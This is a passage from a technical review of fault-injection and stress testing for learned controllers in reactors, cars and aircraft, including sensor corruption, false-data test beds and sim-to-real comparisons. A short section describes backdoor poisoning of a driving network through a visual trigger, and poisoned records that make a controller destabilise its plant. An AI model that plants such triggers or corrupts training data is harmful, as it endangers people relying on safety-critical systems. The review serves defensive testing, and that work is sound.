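Suppose the network has learned to keep the coolant's temperature rise across the core at 30 degrees. The rise is proportional to the reactor's power divided by the coolant flow, which is proportional to the pump speed. The network therefore runs the pump at 60% speed at 75% power, and at 80% speed at full power. Now suppose the pump command sticks at 60% just as the reactor goes from 75% to full power.

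1. **Plant.** The power climbs but the flow doesn't. The temperature rise across the core heads for 30 × 80/60 = 40 degrees, and the fuel gets hotter too.
2. **Controller.** The thermometer shows the change a few seconds later. The network raises its command to 80% and then to 100%, but the pump doesn't respond.
3. **Unfamiliar readings.** The network now receives high temperature, full power and low flow together. Its own commands prevented this combination during training, so its response may be unreliable.
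4. **Recovery.** When the fault clears, the pump jumps from 60% to 100%. The temperature rise falls towards 24 degrees until the network slows the pump. In most water-cooled reactors, colder coolant tends to increase the power, so the fault can disturb the reactor even after it has ended.

A fallback could detect the fault within seconds by comparing the commanded speed with the measured flow, much as NAMAC's discrepancy checker compares predictions with outcomes.

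A weakened pump causes less trouble because feedback makes up for most of the loss. If the pump delivers only 75% of the commanded flow, the network can raise its command to 100%, which gives 75% flow and a temperature rise of 32 degrees. The stuck command is harmless if the reactor stays at 75% power, since 60% is then the right speed. A test that injects the fault under those conditions passes without revealing anything about the controller.

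### Early tools for driving software

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) injected faults into a neural network that drove a simulated car from camera images. The tool could alter the images, corrupt the network's parameters or commands, and delay or drop its output. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly as the delay between the network's output and the car's response grew. One delay was 30 frames, or two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

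Many of the same researchers then built DriveFI, described in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They tested two industrial driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. In 5,000 random injections over several weeks, they found no safety hazard. About 1.9% of the single-bit faults changed a driving command, but the software recovered every time. Another 7.35% of the injections crashed or froze the computer.

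Jha and colleagues give several reasons why random faults did so little harm. The software recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a new value soon replaces a wrong one. It also combines measurements over time and smooths its commands with a PID controller. And on an empty road, even a wrong command may not endanger anyone.

DriveFI therefore looks for moments when a fault would matter. It calculates a safety margin:

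δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. A statistical model of the driving software predicts how each possible fault would change the margin. DriveFI selects the faults that would turn a positive margin into a zero or negative one. In one example, another car changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time.

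From a list of 98,400 possible faults, DriveFI selected 561 in less than four hours. Simulating the whole list would have taken 615 days. When the researchers injected the selected faults, 460 caused a hazard. These 460 came from only 68 of the 7,200 scenes, so whether a fault caused a hazard depended heavily on when it occurred.

### Dropped frames and flipped bits on real hardware

Testing driving software entirely in simulation may miss faults that depend on the computer it will run on. *ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a hardware-in-the-loop platform to test for these faults, and *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) automates the preparation of its test scenarios. A workstation runs the CARLA simulator and sends camera images over a cable to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The Jetson runs the driving software, receiving images 10 times a second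 and sending back commands 100 times a second.

The main driving software has three stages. One neural network interprets the images (perception), a second chooses the car's path (planning), and a PID controller turns the path into driving commands (control). The researchers also tested PilotNet, a single network that turns images directly into steering commands.

The researchers simulated a faulty camera link by delaying some images so long that the perception software treated them as missing. The table gives the share of runs in which the car completed its task.

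| Software and task | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Three stages, sharp turn | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Three stages, overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100% | 100% | 94.16% | 90.33% |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.39% | 98.39% | 92.58% | 84.60% |

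Overtaking was affected most because it depends on up-to-date information about other vehicles. The percentages for the three-stage software are all consistent with 240 runs per setting. If so, the true failure rate on the sharp turn could be up to about 1.2%, despite the perfect score.

The pattern of missing frames also matters. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the car loses three or more in a row about once every two minutes. A link that fails in bursts could lose the same share of frames but leave the car without a new image for several seconds.

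To simulate computing faults, the researchers flipped bits in the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is currently working on. They injected one, three or five faults into perception, planning or control. Control faults did the most harm in all three driving tasks, followed by planning faults and then perception faults. In the sharp turn and in overtaking, the success rate fell most steeply as the number of control faults increased. Overtaking was also sensitive to planning faults, since a lane change depends on timely decisions. Vehicle following was the most stable task. We should expect some decline as faults are added, even if they don't make each other worse. For example, if each fault had an independent 10% chance of ruining a run, the success rate would be 90% with one fault and about 59% with five.

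Faults late in the chain do more harm because fewer stages remain to correct them. If a flipped bit makes the perception network misplace a car in one image, the error lasts only until the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, and the planner and PID controller can smooth it out. A wrong steering command goes straight to the wheels, but it normally lasts only a hundredth of a second. The most harmful control faults may therefore be those that corrupt a value the controller keeps, such as the accumulated error in its integral term. The bit-flip tests used only the three-stage software, so they don't show how a single network like PilotNet would respond.

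FaultGene is a language model that rewrites an ordinary driving scenario to include a specified fault. For the three-stage software, about 89% of FaultGene's scenarios compiled and ran to the end, compared with 55% for a language model without its extra training. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The 1,000 test runs still take 200 hours because the hardware has to run in real time.

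The generated scenarios ranked the driving tasks in the same order of difficulty as the manually prepared ones, but were less accurate about the worst case. With 10% of frames dropped, the overtaking success rate was 62.33% in the generated scenarios and 54.58% in the manual ones.

### A learned signal added to a PID controller

One way to limit the harm from a failed learned controller is to leave a conventional controller in charge. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (Rigby, Wagner and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) does this for the steam temperature of a simulated nuclear plant. A neural network adds a correction to the PID controller's output, which helps the plant follow power changes of 9 to 15% per minute.

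The researchers tested two faults in the learned signal. The plant ran well when the signal disappeared but less well when the signal stuck at a fixed value. In both cases, the PID controller kept the plant stable and eventually returned it to a steady state.

The difference follows from how the two signals combine:

actuator command = PID output + learned signal

If the learned signal disappears, the PID controller runs the plant alone, as in a conventional plant. If the signal sticks at +10 percentage points, the PID controller has to supply −10 to cancel it. Once the temperature is steady and on target, only the integral term can do this, because the other two terms are zero. The integral term builds up only while an error persists. With K₂ = 0.05 percentage points per degree-second, reaching −10 takes 200 degree-seconds of accumulated error, such as an error of 2 degrees for 100 seconds.

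This suggests keeping the learned signal small enough for the PID controller to cancel. Engineers could also cut off a stuck signal, since a missing signal is the easier fault. The software can't assume that a constant signal is stuck, because the best-performing network, by design, made no correction when only a very small one was needed. Numbering each message would reveal a frozen computer, but not a running program that keeps producing the same wrong value.

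Both faults affected only the learned signal. They don't show what would happen if a valve stuck or the PID controller itself failed.

### Faults seen in training and new faults

Some learned controllers are meant to keep working after a fault. To judge them, a tester needs to know which faults their training included.

In *Fault-tolerant control system for once-through steam generator based on reinforcement learning algorithm*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested a network that adjusts the water supply to a simulated steam generator. The faults were in the pressure sensor, which read too low, read 10% too high or stuck at one value. The network brought the pressure close to its target in all three cases, while a PID controller did not.

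This is weak evidence that the network can handle new faults, because the researchers tested only one size of each fault. They also gave the PID controller no information about the fault, and they acknowledge that it could have coped if they had. All the network's inputs came from the pressure measurement, which doesn't track the real pressure when the sensor is stuck at one value. The network must therefore have relied on something else, such as training on that fault or the true pressure from the simulator.

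Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, kept training and testing separate. They trained two networks to fly a simulated Cessna Citation business jet with no faults, then tested them on six failures:

- a rudder jammed at 15 degrees
- ailerons with 70% less effect
- an elevator with a much smaller range of movement
- the loss of part of the tail
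- ice on the wings
- cargo sliding to the back of the cabin

The aircraft stayed stable in all six tests. With the weakened ailerons, the controller more than doubled their movement and followed the commanded roll almost as well as before. With the jammed rudder, the aircraft completed its climb but flew with a roll error of about 15 degrees.

This may be partly because the networks output changes to the controls instead of absolute positions. The networks can keep adding to the command while an error persists, much like the integral term of a PID controller. Li and colleagues' steam generator controller also works in small increments.

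The researchers also retrained the controller on each failure. It performed no better, or worse, in five of the six cases, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning to fly a damaged aircraft. Training was unreliable even without faults, and only 7 of 27 attempts produced a controller that met the accuracy target. The results come from a successful attempt, so an engineer could not expect to match them by training a controller once.

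*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026) compared familiar and new faults more systematically on a simulated small drone. In training, an aileron or the rudder stuck at one of five positions. The new fault was a "flutter" lasting up to ten seconds, in which the stuck position jumped every 0.2 to 1 second. They ran 1,000 tests for each set of conditions.

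The study compared three designs. One was a plain network that received a description of the fault as an extra input. In the other two, a second network used the description to adjust the main one. The table gives the largest distance from the intended path in any test with a faulty rudder.

| Controller | Stuck rudder | Fluttering rudder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 36.83 m | 159.91 m |
| First adjustable design | 21.34 m | 26.73 m |
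| Second adjustable design | 21.55 m | 29.91 m |

Testing only stuck rudders would have missed most of the difference. The adjustable designs were also sensitive to details of their construction. One version of the second design had an average peak error of more than 150 metres in flutter, although a smaller version and a larger one both succeeded.

All the controllers received a correct description of the fault throughout. A real aircraft would have to diagnose the fault from its sensor readings, and the diagnosis could be late or wrong. The faults also affected only one control surface at a time.

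*MAVEN* (2026) trains a quadrotor's controller to infer the fault from its recent flight, so it doesn't need a description of the fault. Training included losses of 10 to 50% of one rotor's thrust, but the quadrotor also completed a simulated track after losing 60%. The aircraft could physically manage this loss because its rotors together can lift 3.5 times its weight. Each rotor needs only about 29% of its full thrust to hover, and one that has lost 60% can still supply 40%.

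### From pass rates to failure rates

The share of injected faults that a controller survives depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses. DriveFI's random injections caused no hazards, while 82% of its selected faults did. FaultGene's developers also favoured harmful faults. They could make a fault stronger or change its starting time if it had no visible effect in a trial scenario. Choosing harmful faults is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting pass rate doesn't measure the controller's chance of surviving a fault in service.

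To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to weight each fault by how often it occurs:

failures per hour = Σ rᵢqᵢ

Here rᵢ is the number of times fault i occurs per hour and qᵢ is the probability that it leads to failure. The tester estimates qᵢ by injecting the fault at ordinary moments, with its natural range of sizes and durations. In a hypothetical test campaign for the cooling loop, the tester injects each of three faults 100 times.

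| Fault | Occurrences per million hours | Failed runs out of 100 | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump command sticks | 1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Pump loses 25% of its flow | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Messages stop for five seconds | 10,000 | 0 | 0 to 300 |

The controller passes 86% of the 300 runs. The best estimate from the table is 2.4 failures per million hours, nearly all from the weakened pump. But although the controller passes all 100 runs in which messages stop, that is too few to rule out a 3% chance of failure each time. Messages stop 10,000 times in a million hours, so this fault could cause up to 300 failures in that time. The tester should therefore run more tests of it.

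Fault rates may be hard to find, especially for a new computer with little service history. The rate of harmful bit flips also depends on how much of the computer's memory has error correction.

Combinations of faults quickly become too numerous to test. The example campaign for FaultGene has 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, or 50 for each type. Testing every pair 50 times would take 9,500 runs, or about 79 days on the same hardware. Testers can reduce the number of runs by starting with pairs that often occur together or affect the same part of the plant.

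Some faults occur together because they share a cause, such as a power supply failure that disables both the pump and the thermometer in the cooling loop. Injecting faults one at a time misses these common-cause failures. A tester can instead inject the cause by cutting the simulated power supply, but only if the simulator models what is connected to it. Backup systems need this test too. Jha and colleagues expect a backup to take over when a fault crashes or freezes a car's main computer, but a backup on the same power supply could fail too.

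## Feeding the controller corrupted data

A cooling loop can overheat if its controller receives wrong readings, even when the pump and computer work properly. Data can be corrupted in operation or in training. In operation, bad values reach a trained controller through its inputs, and a tester can add them to any simulated run. Bad training data change the controller itself, so it may fail even when every reading it later receives is correct.

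### Types of corruption in operation

In the table, x(t) is the true value at time t and y(t) is the value that reaches the controller.

| Type | Equation | Cooling-loop example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + n(t), with n(t) random | Thermometer reading flickers by 0.2 degrees |
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b | Thermometer always reads two degrees low |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + rt | Error grows by 0.1 degrees a minute |
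| Missing value | No y(t), so the controller needs a substitute, often the last valid reading | Flow meter goes silent |
| Stale value | y(t) = x(t − d) | Temperature is 30 seconds old |
| Falsification | y(t) = a(t), with a(t) chosen by someone | Recorded normal readings replace the real ones |

Noise and deliberate falsification can affect a controller very differently even when they change the data by the same amount, as with the random and the carefully chosen changes to the taxiing aircraft's camera images.

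Slow drift can be harder to detect than a sudden jump. Suppose the cooling-loop network again aims for a temperature rise of 30 degrees across the core, and a simple check rejects any thermometer reading that changes by more than two degrees in a second. If the outlet thermometer suddenly reads six degrees low, the check catches the error at once. If the same error builds up over an hour, the reading shifts by less than 0.002 degrees a second, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

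The network's response also masks the drift. As the reading falls, the network slows the pump until the displayed rise returns to 30 degrees. After an hour, the display still shows 30, but the true rise is 36 degrees and the pump is running at 67% speed instead of 80%. A better check would compare the displayed rise with the rise expected from the reactor's power and the coolant flow. With a three-degree limit, it would raise the alarm after half an hour. A tighter limit would give an earlier warning but more false alarms, because the power and flow readings also contain errors.

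### Giving every controller the same random events

Two controllers may get different results simply because one had worse luck. Testers can avoid this with a paired design, in which every controller faces the same weather, disturbances and sensor errors. If A and B are the results of two controllers, the variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

When both controllers face the same random events, a run that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so their results have positive covariance. The difference between their results therefore has a lower variance than it would with separate random events, where the covariance is zero. If the two results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, the paired test needs a hundredth as many runs for the same precision.

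The tester has to draw the events in advance or use a separate stream of random numbers for each source. Otherwise one extra draw in one run would shift all the later events. The readings will still differ between controllers, because each controller's actions change the plant.

### A month in a simulated building

Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, used this design to test ventilation rules in a simulated building complex with 20 zones. Every 15 minutes for 30 days, each rule decided whether to boost a zone's ventilation by 80%. There were five rules:

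- **No control** never boosts the ventilation.
- **The reference rule** reads the true carbon dioxide level and boosts at 1,000 parts per million (ppm) or more.
- **The raw rule** applies the same threshold to the latest valid sensor reading.
- **The filtered rule** applies it to the median of the last three valid readings.
- **The fault-aware rule** also uses the median, but rejects readings that are out of range or jump by more than 800 ppm. If it has no usable estimate, it goes by how many people are in the zone.

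Without control, carbon dioxide was above 1,000 ppm 48.2% of the time. The reference rule reduced this to 41.3% and raised the average comfort score from 73.3 to 84.3 out of 100. Saad Saoud then varied drift and missing data separately before combining them. The table shows how often two of the rules disagreed with the reference rule and how much comfort they lost relative to it.

| Sensor condition | Raw: decisions that differ | Raw: comfort lost | Fault-aware: decisions that differ | Fault-aware: comfort lost |
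|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal drift, 0.8% missing | 2.6% | 0.001 | 6.3% | 0.11 |
| Eight times normal drift, 1% missing | 7.0% | 0.08 | 8.6% | 0.18 |
| Normal drift, 20% missing | 3.9% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 0.18 |
| Four times normal drift, 20% missing | 5.3% | 0.06 | 7.4% | 0.21 |

The last row shows the harshest of 16 conditions, which combined four levels of drift with four levels of missing data. Across the 48 combinations of these conditions with the three rules that relied on sensors, none reached the limits Saad Saoud had set beforehand: 10% of decisions, a change of two percentage points in the time above 1,000 ppm, or one comfort point. The carbon dioxide limit is loose, since control itself improved the time above 1,000 ppm by only seven points, but the reported gaps were well below the limit.

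Wrong decisions did little harm for several reasons. Most came when the level was close to the threshold, where either choice is reasonable. Unnecessary boosts and missed boosts roughly cancelled out. The air responds slowly, with a time constant of 45 minutes, so one wrong decision has a limited effect. The drift was also modest, a random walk of about 6 ppm a day that produces a typical error of only about 33 ppm after 30 days.

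The fault-aware rule did worse than the raw rule because of its median filter. When carbon dioxide is rising steadily, the median of three readings is the middle one, which is 15 minutes older than the latest. Adding the filter alone to the raw rule raised disagreement from 2.6% to 6.3%. Adding either the range check or the jump check alone made almost no difference, because the simulated sensor could not produce an out-of-range value and the drift was far too slow to trigger the jump check. The study therefore does not show whether the checks would help against the sudden faults they were designed for.

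Saad Saoud did not test a steady bias but expects it to be more damaging, because it always pushes readings across the threshold in the same direction.

None of the five rules is learned, and the building is not modelled on a real one. The test design still works for a neural network. A tester can run the network with true and with corrupted readings under the same events, then measure the sensor error, the change in the network's decisions and the effect on the plant. The reassuring results are less likely to carry over, because these rules could only switch a boost on or off, whereas slight noise on one thermometer caused large errors in NAMAC's recurrent network. The reported outcomes are also averages over a month, which can hide a brief failure, and a reactor can exceed its temperature limit within a minute.

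### Filling in missing readings

Some controllers replace a missing reading with a forecast. *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks* (2026) describes a learned controller that reduces the energy lost in a simulated fluid flow. When a sensor fails, a trained forecaster estimates the missing reading from earlier readings and control actions. In five scenarios with failure probabilities of up to 50%, the controller did almost as well as with complete data.

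If failures occur at a 50% rate and are independent from one time step to the next, half of the gaps last only one step. A long outage is a harder test, especially during an accident. If the cooling loop's thermometer stops reporting just as a filter clogs, a forecaster trained on normal operation will probably predict a normal temperature.

Repeating the last value is simpler, but it suits some signals better than others. *Testing and Demonstration of Machine Learning Algorithms for Secure Remote Control* (El-Genk, Schriener and Shaheen, 2025) uses it for the link between a remote operator and a simulated microreactor, where a neural network moves the control rods. If a message is late or lost, the system keeps following the operator's last command, and in a long outage it puts the plant in a safe state. The last command is usually still right because power targets change rarely, but the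 last temperature reading could be badly out of date within seconds of a pump failure.

### Noisy power readings in a microreactor

*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem et al., 2025) compares learned controllers with a PID controller on a simulated 22-megawatt reactor. The controllers follow a changing power target by rotating eight drums that surround the core and absorb more or fewer neutrons depending on their angle. One learned controller moves all the drums together, and another runs a copy of the same network for each drum.

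In a 200-second test with exact readings, the average error was 0.15% of full power for the single network, 0.39% for the eight copies and 0.37% for the PID controller. The drums turned through a total of 92 to 95 degrees under all three, which was the study's measure of control effort.

They then added Gaussian noise to the power reading, with a standard deviation of up to 5% of full power, and did 50 runs at each noise level. As the noise increased, both learned controllers soon had smaller errors than the PID controller and moved the drums less. The researchers published these results as a graph, without a table of values.

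The PID controller's settings probably explain much of its difficulty. Its third term multiplies the change in error from one second to the next by 0.3. With noise of 2%, two successive readings typically differ by about 2.8 percentage points because of noise alone, so this term commands a drum speed of about 0.85 degrees per second, above the drums' limit of 0.5. The researchers had chosen the settings that gave the lowest error with exact readings. An engineer expecting noise would reduce the third term or smooth the reading first, and Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that practical controllers usually receive filtered data. The learned controllers also had more information, including the drum angle, and the researchers think this helped them.

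The learned controllers' advantage did not extend to long runs. Over 20,000 seconds with exact readings, the PID controller's average error was 0.006%, compared with 0.26% for the single network and 0.19% for the eight copies. Tunkle and colleagues did not test accidents or a biased power reading. If the reading is always two percentage points low, a controller that relies on it will hold the reactor two points above its target.

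The University of Michigan's press summary, *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, reports "up to 150% lower control costs" for the learned controllers. The preprint doesn't give this figure, and a control cost can't fall by more than 100%. If the figure means that the PID controller turned the drums 150% further than the learned controllers did, the reduction would be 60%.

### Training against an adversary

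In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained four simulated cars to merge while an adversary corrupted their observations. The adversary is a neural network that adds errors, up to a fixed size, to one car's view of another car's position and speed, with both cars chosen at random. It learns to reduce the cars' total reward while the cars learn to cope with the errors.

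The main design includes a recurrent network that uses earlier observations to detect wrong data about each neighbouring car and estimate the true values. It identified 95.8% of corrupted observations, with 37 false alarms in 59,748 normal ones, and cut the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres.

The researchers tested three adversarially trained designs with several sources of error to find out whether the training helps against unfamiliar errors. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

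| Source of errors in the test | With recurrent network | Same training method, no recurrent network | Basic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.4% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Adversary from the design's own training | 6.8% | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| Random errors | 10.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| New adversary, trained against the finished cars | 10.1% | 15.2% | 21.6% |

The recurrent network gave only partial protection. With it, random errors and the new adversary each caused about four times as many collisions as error-free data. Shi and colleagues call the decline against the new adversary marginal, a description that is hard to accept for a safety measure.

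The table also can't show how much of the protection came from the adversary. In a separate experiment, the recurrent design was trained on random errors instead and had a collision rate of 12.9% when tested on them. This is higher than the table's 10.4%, but the table reports the best of six training attempts, so selection alone might explain the difference. The evidence that the recurrent network helped is stronger, since it nearly halved collisions under random errors.

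The adversary was not trained specifically to cause crashes, because the cars' reward also depends on how quickly they merge. When the researchers set a new adversary against basic cars trained on random errors, the collision rate fell from 21.2% to 18.4% and merging took longer. A tester concerned about collisions should reward the adversary for collisions, as in adaptive stress testing.

All of these errors were limited amounts added to position and speed, so the results provide little evidence about missing or stale data. In two example runs, the recurrent network flagged a sudden six-metre jump immediately but took three time steps longer to flag a drift of one metre per step. By then, the drift had reached four metres.

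### False readings in reactor test beds

Reactor researchers study falsified data using test beds that connect a plant simulator to real control equipment over a network. Do, Meece and colleagues (2026), in *iFAN Ecosystem*, describe one that has a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor and a real industrial controller. In one demonstration, they replaced a cooling-water temperature of about 14.8°C with a false value of 200°C. The false value passed through the controller to a three-dimensional model of the plant, confirming that the test bed carries false data from end to end. A simple range check would reject such a value, so the demonstration was not a demanding test of detection.

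In a subtler case, the industrial controller regulated the water level in a steam generator while a hidden routine altered its sensor inputs or commands to cause small oscillations. Reactor power and water level looked almost normal, but the water supply pumps oscillated fast enough to damage them. A failure criterion based only on power and level would miss this failure, so testers also need limits on the strain on the equipment.

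The test bed itself can cause failures. If the simulator pauses while the controller keeps running, the controller keeps accumulating an error that no longer changes and may send an extreme command when the simulation resumes. Do and colleagues therefore make the controller freeze and reset with the simulator.

False data can also be realistic. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) uses records from a research reactor at Purdue University. The researchers took neutron counts from a real shutdown and blended them into a period of steady operation over ten seconds, while the control rod positions still indicated high power. The counts look genuine on their own and can be detected as false only by comparing them with other signals. In harder versions, the researchers falsified two or five signals at once.

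That study tested only detection. A controller acting on the false counts might withdraw the control rods to restore the apparently lost power, which would push the real power above its target. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a two-way link between the reactor and its simulation. Purdue may eventually be able to use this system to study such responses.

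Research on learned controllers has so far been largely separate from research on false data. El-Genk and colleagues ran a trained network on a test bed of this kind but gave it simulated readings without sensor noise. Do and colleagues used a conventional controller, as did the false-data tests of reactor startup and pressure control in *ISNPS Tech Report 95*.

### Corrupted training data

Few experiments have examined how corrupted training data affect controllers. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), researchers trained a network to drive a simulated car by imitating recorded examples. They first added a visual mark to a small share of the images, all showing the same driving action. After training, the mark alone could make the network choose that action, but the network still scored close to normal in ordinary tests.

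Methods that rely on a disturbance model will probably miss this weakness. The mark does not occur in normal driving, so neither random sampling nor a scripted list of accidents is likely to include it. Engineers are more likely to find it by inspecting the training data.

Training data can also be corrupted by accident. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tests learning methods on recorded runs with four kinds of damage: noisy states, noisy actions, reversed rewards and shuffled sequences of events. A fixed random seed gives every method the same damaged data, which applies the paired design to training. One seed covers only one random pattern of damage, so a tester should repeat the comparison with several seeds.

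Corrupted records can turn a stabilizing controller into a destabilizing one. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) studies this for linear controllers calculated directly from recorded data, without a neural network. The attacker alters the records before the design begins, without touching the plant or its sensors. The attacker wants any controller that would stabilize the system described by the altered records to destabilize the real one.

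In a simple invented example, a temperature deviation x becomes 1.2x + u after one time step, where u is the control action. If the log records every deviation with the wrong sign, the data fit 1.2x − u instead. An engineer who trusts the log might choose u = x, expecting the deviation to shrink to 0.2x, but on the real plant it is multiplied by 2.2 at every step. Any rule u = kx that shrinks the deviation under the fitted model has k between 0.2 and 2.2, and every such rule makes the real deviation grow.

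A simulator built from the plant's physics would expose this error in the first run, but one fitted to the same corrupted log would contain the error too, so the controller would pass the test.

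## Running the same tests in simulation and on real vehicles

Testers can find out how far to trust a simulator by running the same test on the real system and comparing the results. Most published comparisons involve driving, because a small electric car costs little and can leave its lane without hurting anyone. Testers look for false confidence, where a controller passes in simulation but fails on the real system, because it can put a dangerous controller into service. They also look for false alarms, where a controller fails only in simulation, because these waste engineers' time and may lead them to change a controller that works.

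### Where a simulation can differ

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six components. Each can be real or simulated and can contribute to the reality gap.

| Component | Example of a gap |
|---|---|
| Scene (road and weather) | The simulated road has no oil patches |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers never hesitate |
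| Sensing | Simulated camera images have no glare |
| Localization (the car's estimate of its own position) | The simulator supplies the exact position |
| Actuation (steering, brakes and vehicle motion) | Simulated brakes respond instantly |
| Computing | Every simulated calculation finishes on time |

Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) point out in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* that simulators often assume fixed computing times. On a real car, several programs share one computer and the delay varies. When a racing car is close to the limit of its tyres' grip, a rare long delay can matter more than the average delay. If the software usually responds in 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200, a car travelling at 50 metres per second will occasionally cover 10 metres before it reacts, instead of the usual 1.

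Gaps between the simulator and the real vehicle can also add up. If the position estimate is late, the car aims for the wrong point, and if the steering command is late too, the car has less time to correct the mistake, even though either delay might be harmless alone.

### Realistic images and correct verdicts

A simulator can look realistic and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second has to stop for an obstacle 22 metres ahead. The real car takes 0.25 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is

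15 × 0.25 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 22.5 metres

and it hits the obstacle. A simulator that assumes a reaction time of 0.20 seconds gives a stopping distance of 21.75 metres, and the simulated car passes. More realistic images would not fix this error. If the obstacle were 40 metres away, the error would not matter.

Correcting one error can even make a simulator's prediction worse. Suppose another simulator assumes a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. It gives a stopping distance of 22.6 metres and correctly predicts a collision, because the two errors almost cancel out. When engineers correct the reaction time to 0.25 seconds, the distance falls to 21.1 metres and the simulator wrongly predicts that the car will stop in time, even though it now models the real car more closely.

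A gap between simulation and reality affects a test result only if it changes how the controller behaves and the new behaviour changes the verdict. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers need evidence of both changes.

### A thousand paired tests

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests both in simulation and on a real car, with these invented results.

| | Real car fails | Real car passes | Total |
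|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation fails | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Simulation passes | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The simulation and the real car agree in 970 of 1,000 tests (97%). However, the simulation misses 20 of the 50 real failures (40%), and a quarter of the failures it reports are false alarms. Agreement is high mainly because most of the tests are easy to pass. A program that predicted a pass for every test would agree with the real car 95% of the time. Adding 9,000 easy tests that pass in both settings would raise the simulation's agreement to 99.7% without making it any better at finding failures.

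Comparing total failure rates is also misleading. The simulated rate of 4% is close to the real rate of 5% because the false alarms partly offset the missed failures. With 20 false alarms instead of 10, the two rates would match, but the simulation would still miss 40% of the real failures.

The simulation found 60% of the 50 real failures. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 74%.

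*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing low-fidelity simulators with high-fidelity ones in 592 scenarios, using two driving systems. The simulators agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but the paper reports that the low-fidelity simulators found only 25.4% and 11.3% of the high-fidelity failures. Its figures conflict on which of these two shares belongs to which system and on whether missed failures or false alarms were more common.

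The difference was even clearer in searches for failures in which another car cuts in. Six searches with the low-fidelity simulator, each of about 600 runs, found no failures that also occurred in the high-fidelity one. Searches with the high-fidelity simulator found an average of 129 failures in about 320 runs. The study did not include a real car, so it cannot show how often the high-fidelity simulator's results would hold for one.

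### An early comparison on a small car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of both. They tested three neural network designs that steer from camera images. They trained each design separately on simulated and real images, so some of the differences they found may come from the training rather than the simulator.

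In ordinary driving, the simulated and real cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering commands, but their positions in the lane differed. Comparing only the commands would not have revealed this difference.

The researchers then added blur, noise, artificial weather and other changes to the camera images during the drive. The cars completed a lap without leaving the track in 88 of 285 simulated runs and 79 of 285 real ones. The totals are close, but of the 86 successful simulated runs that the researchers examined, 25 (29%) had failed in the matching real run.

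The size and direction of the gap between simulated and real results depended on the type of disturbance. With changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation, 18 of 45 runs succeeded in simulation but only 7 of 45 on the real track. Image changes calculated to mislead the networks caused more failures in simulation, and one design failed 8 of 12 simulated runs but none of the real ones. The researchers suggest that noise in real images makes these attacks less effective. Searches that alter individual pixels, such as the one on the taxiing aircraft, may therefore find failures that would not occur on a real vehicle.

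Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. They measured how uncertain each network was about its steering and considered repeating only the runs with above-median uncertainty. This would have avoided 44 of the 86 real tests but missed 4 of the 25 real failures, or 16%. In all four, the car left the track and did not recover. The researchers describe the loss as just 5%, which is the four missed failures as a share of all 86 tests.

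### Four ways to run the same test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced simulated components with real ones to find out which gaps mattered most. They used a small car with a camera and a laser depth sensor, and ran matching obstacle courses in up to four ways:

- **Software-in-the-loop:** the car, sensors and room are all simulated.
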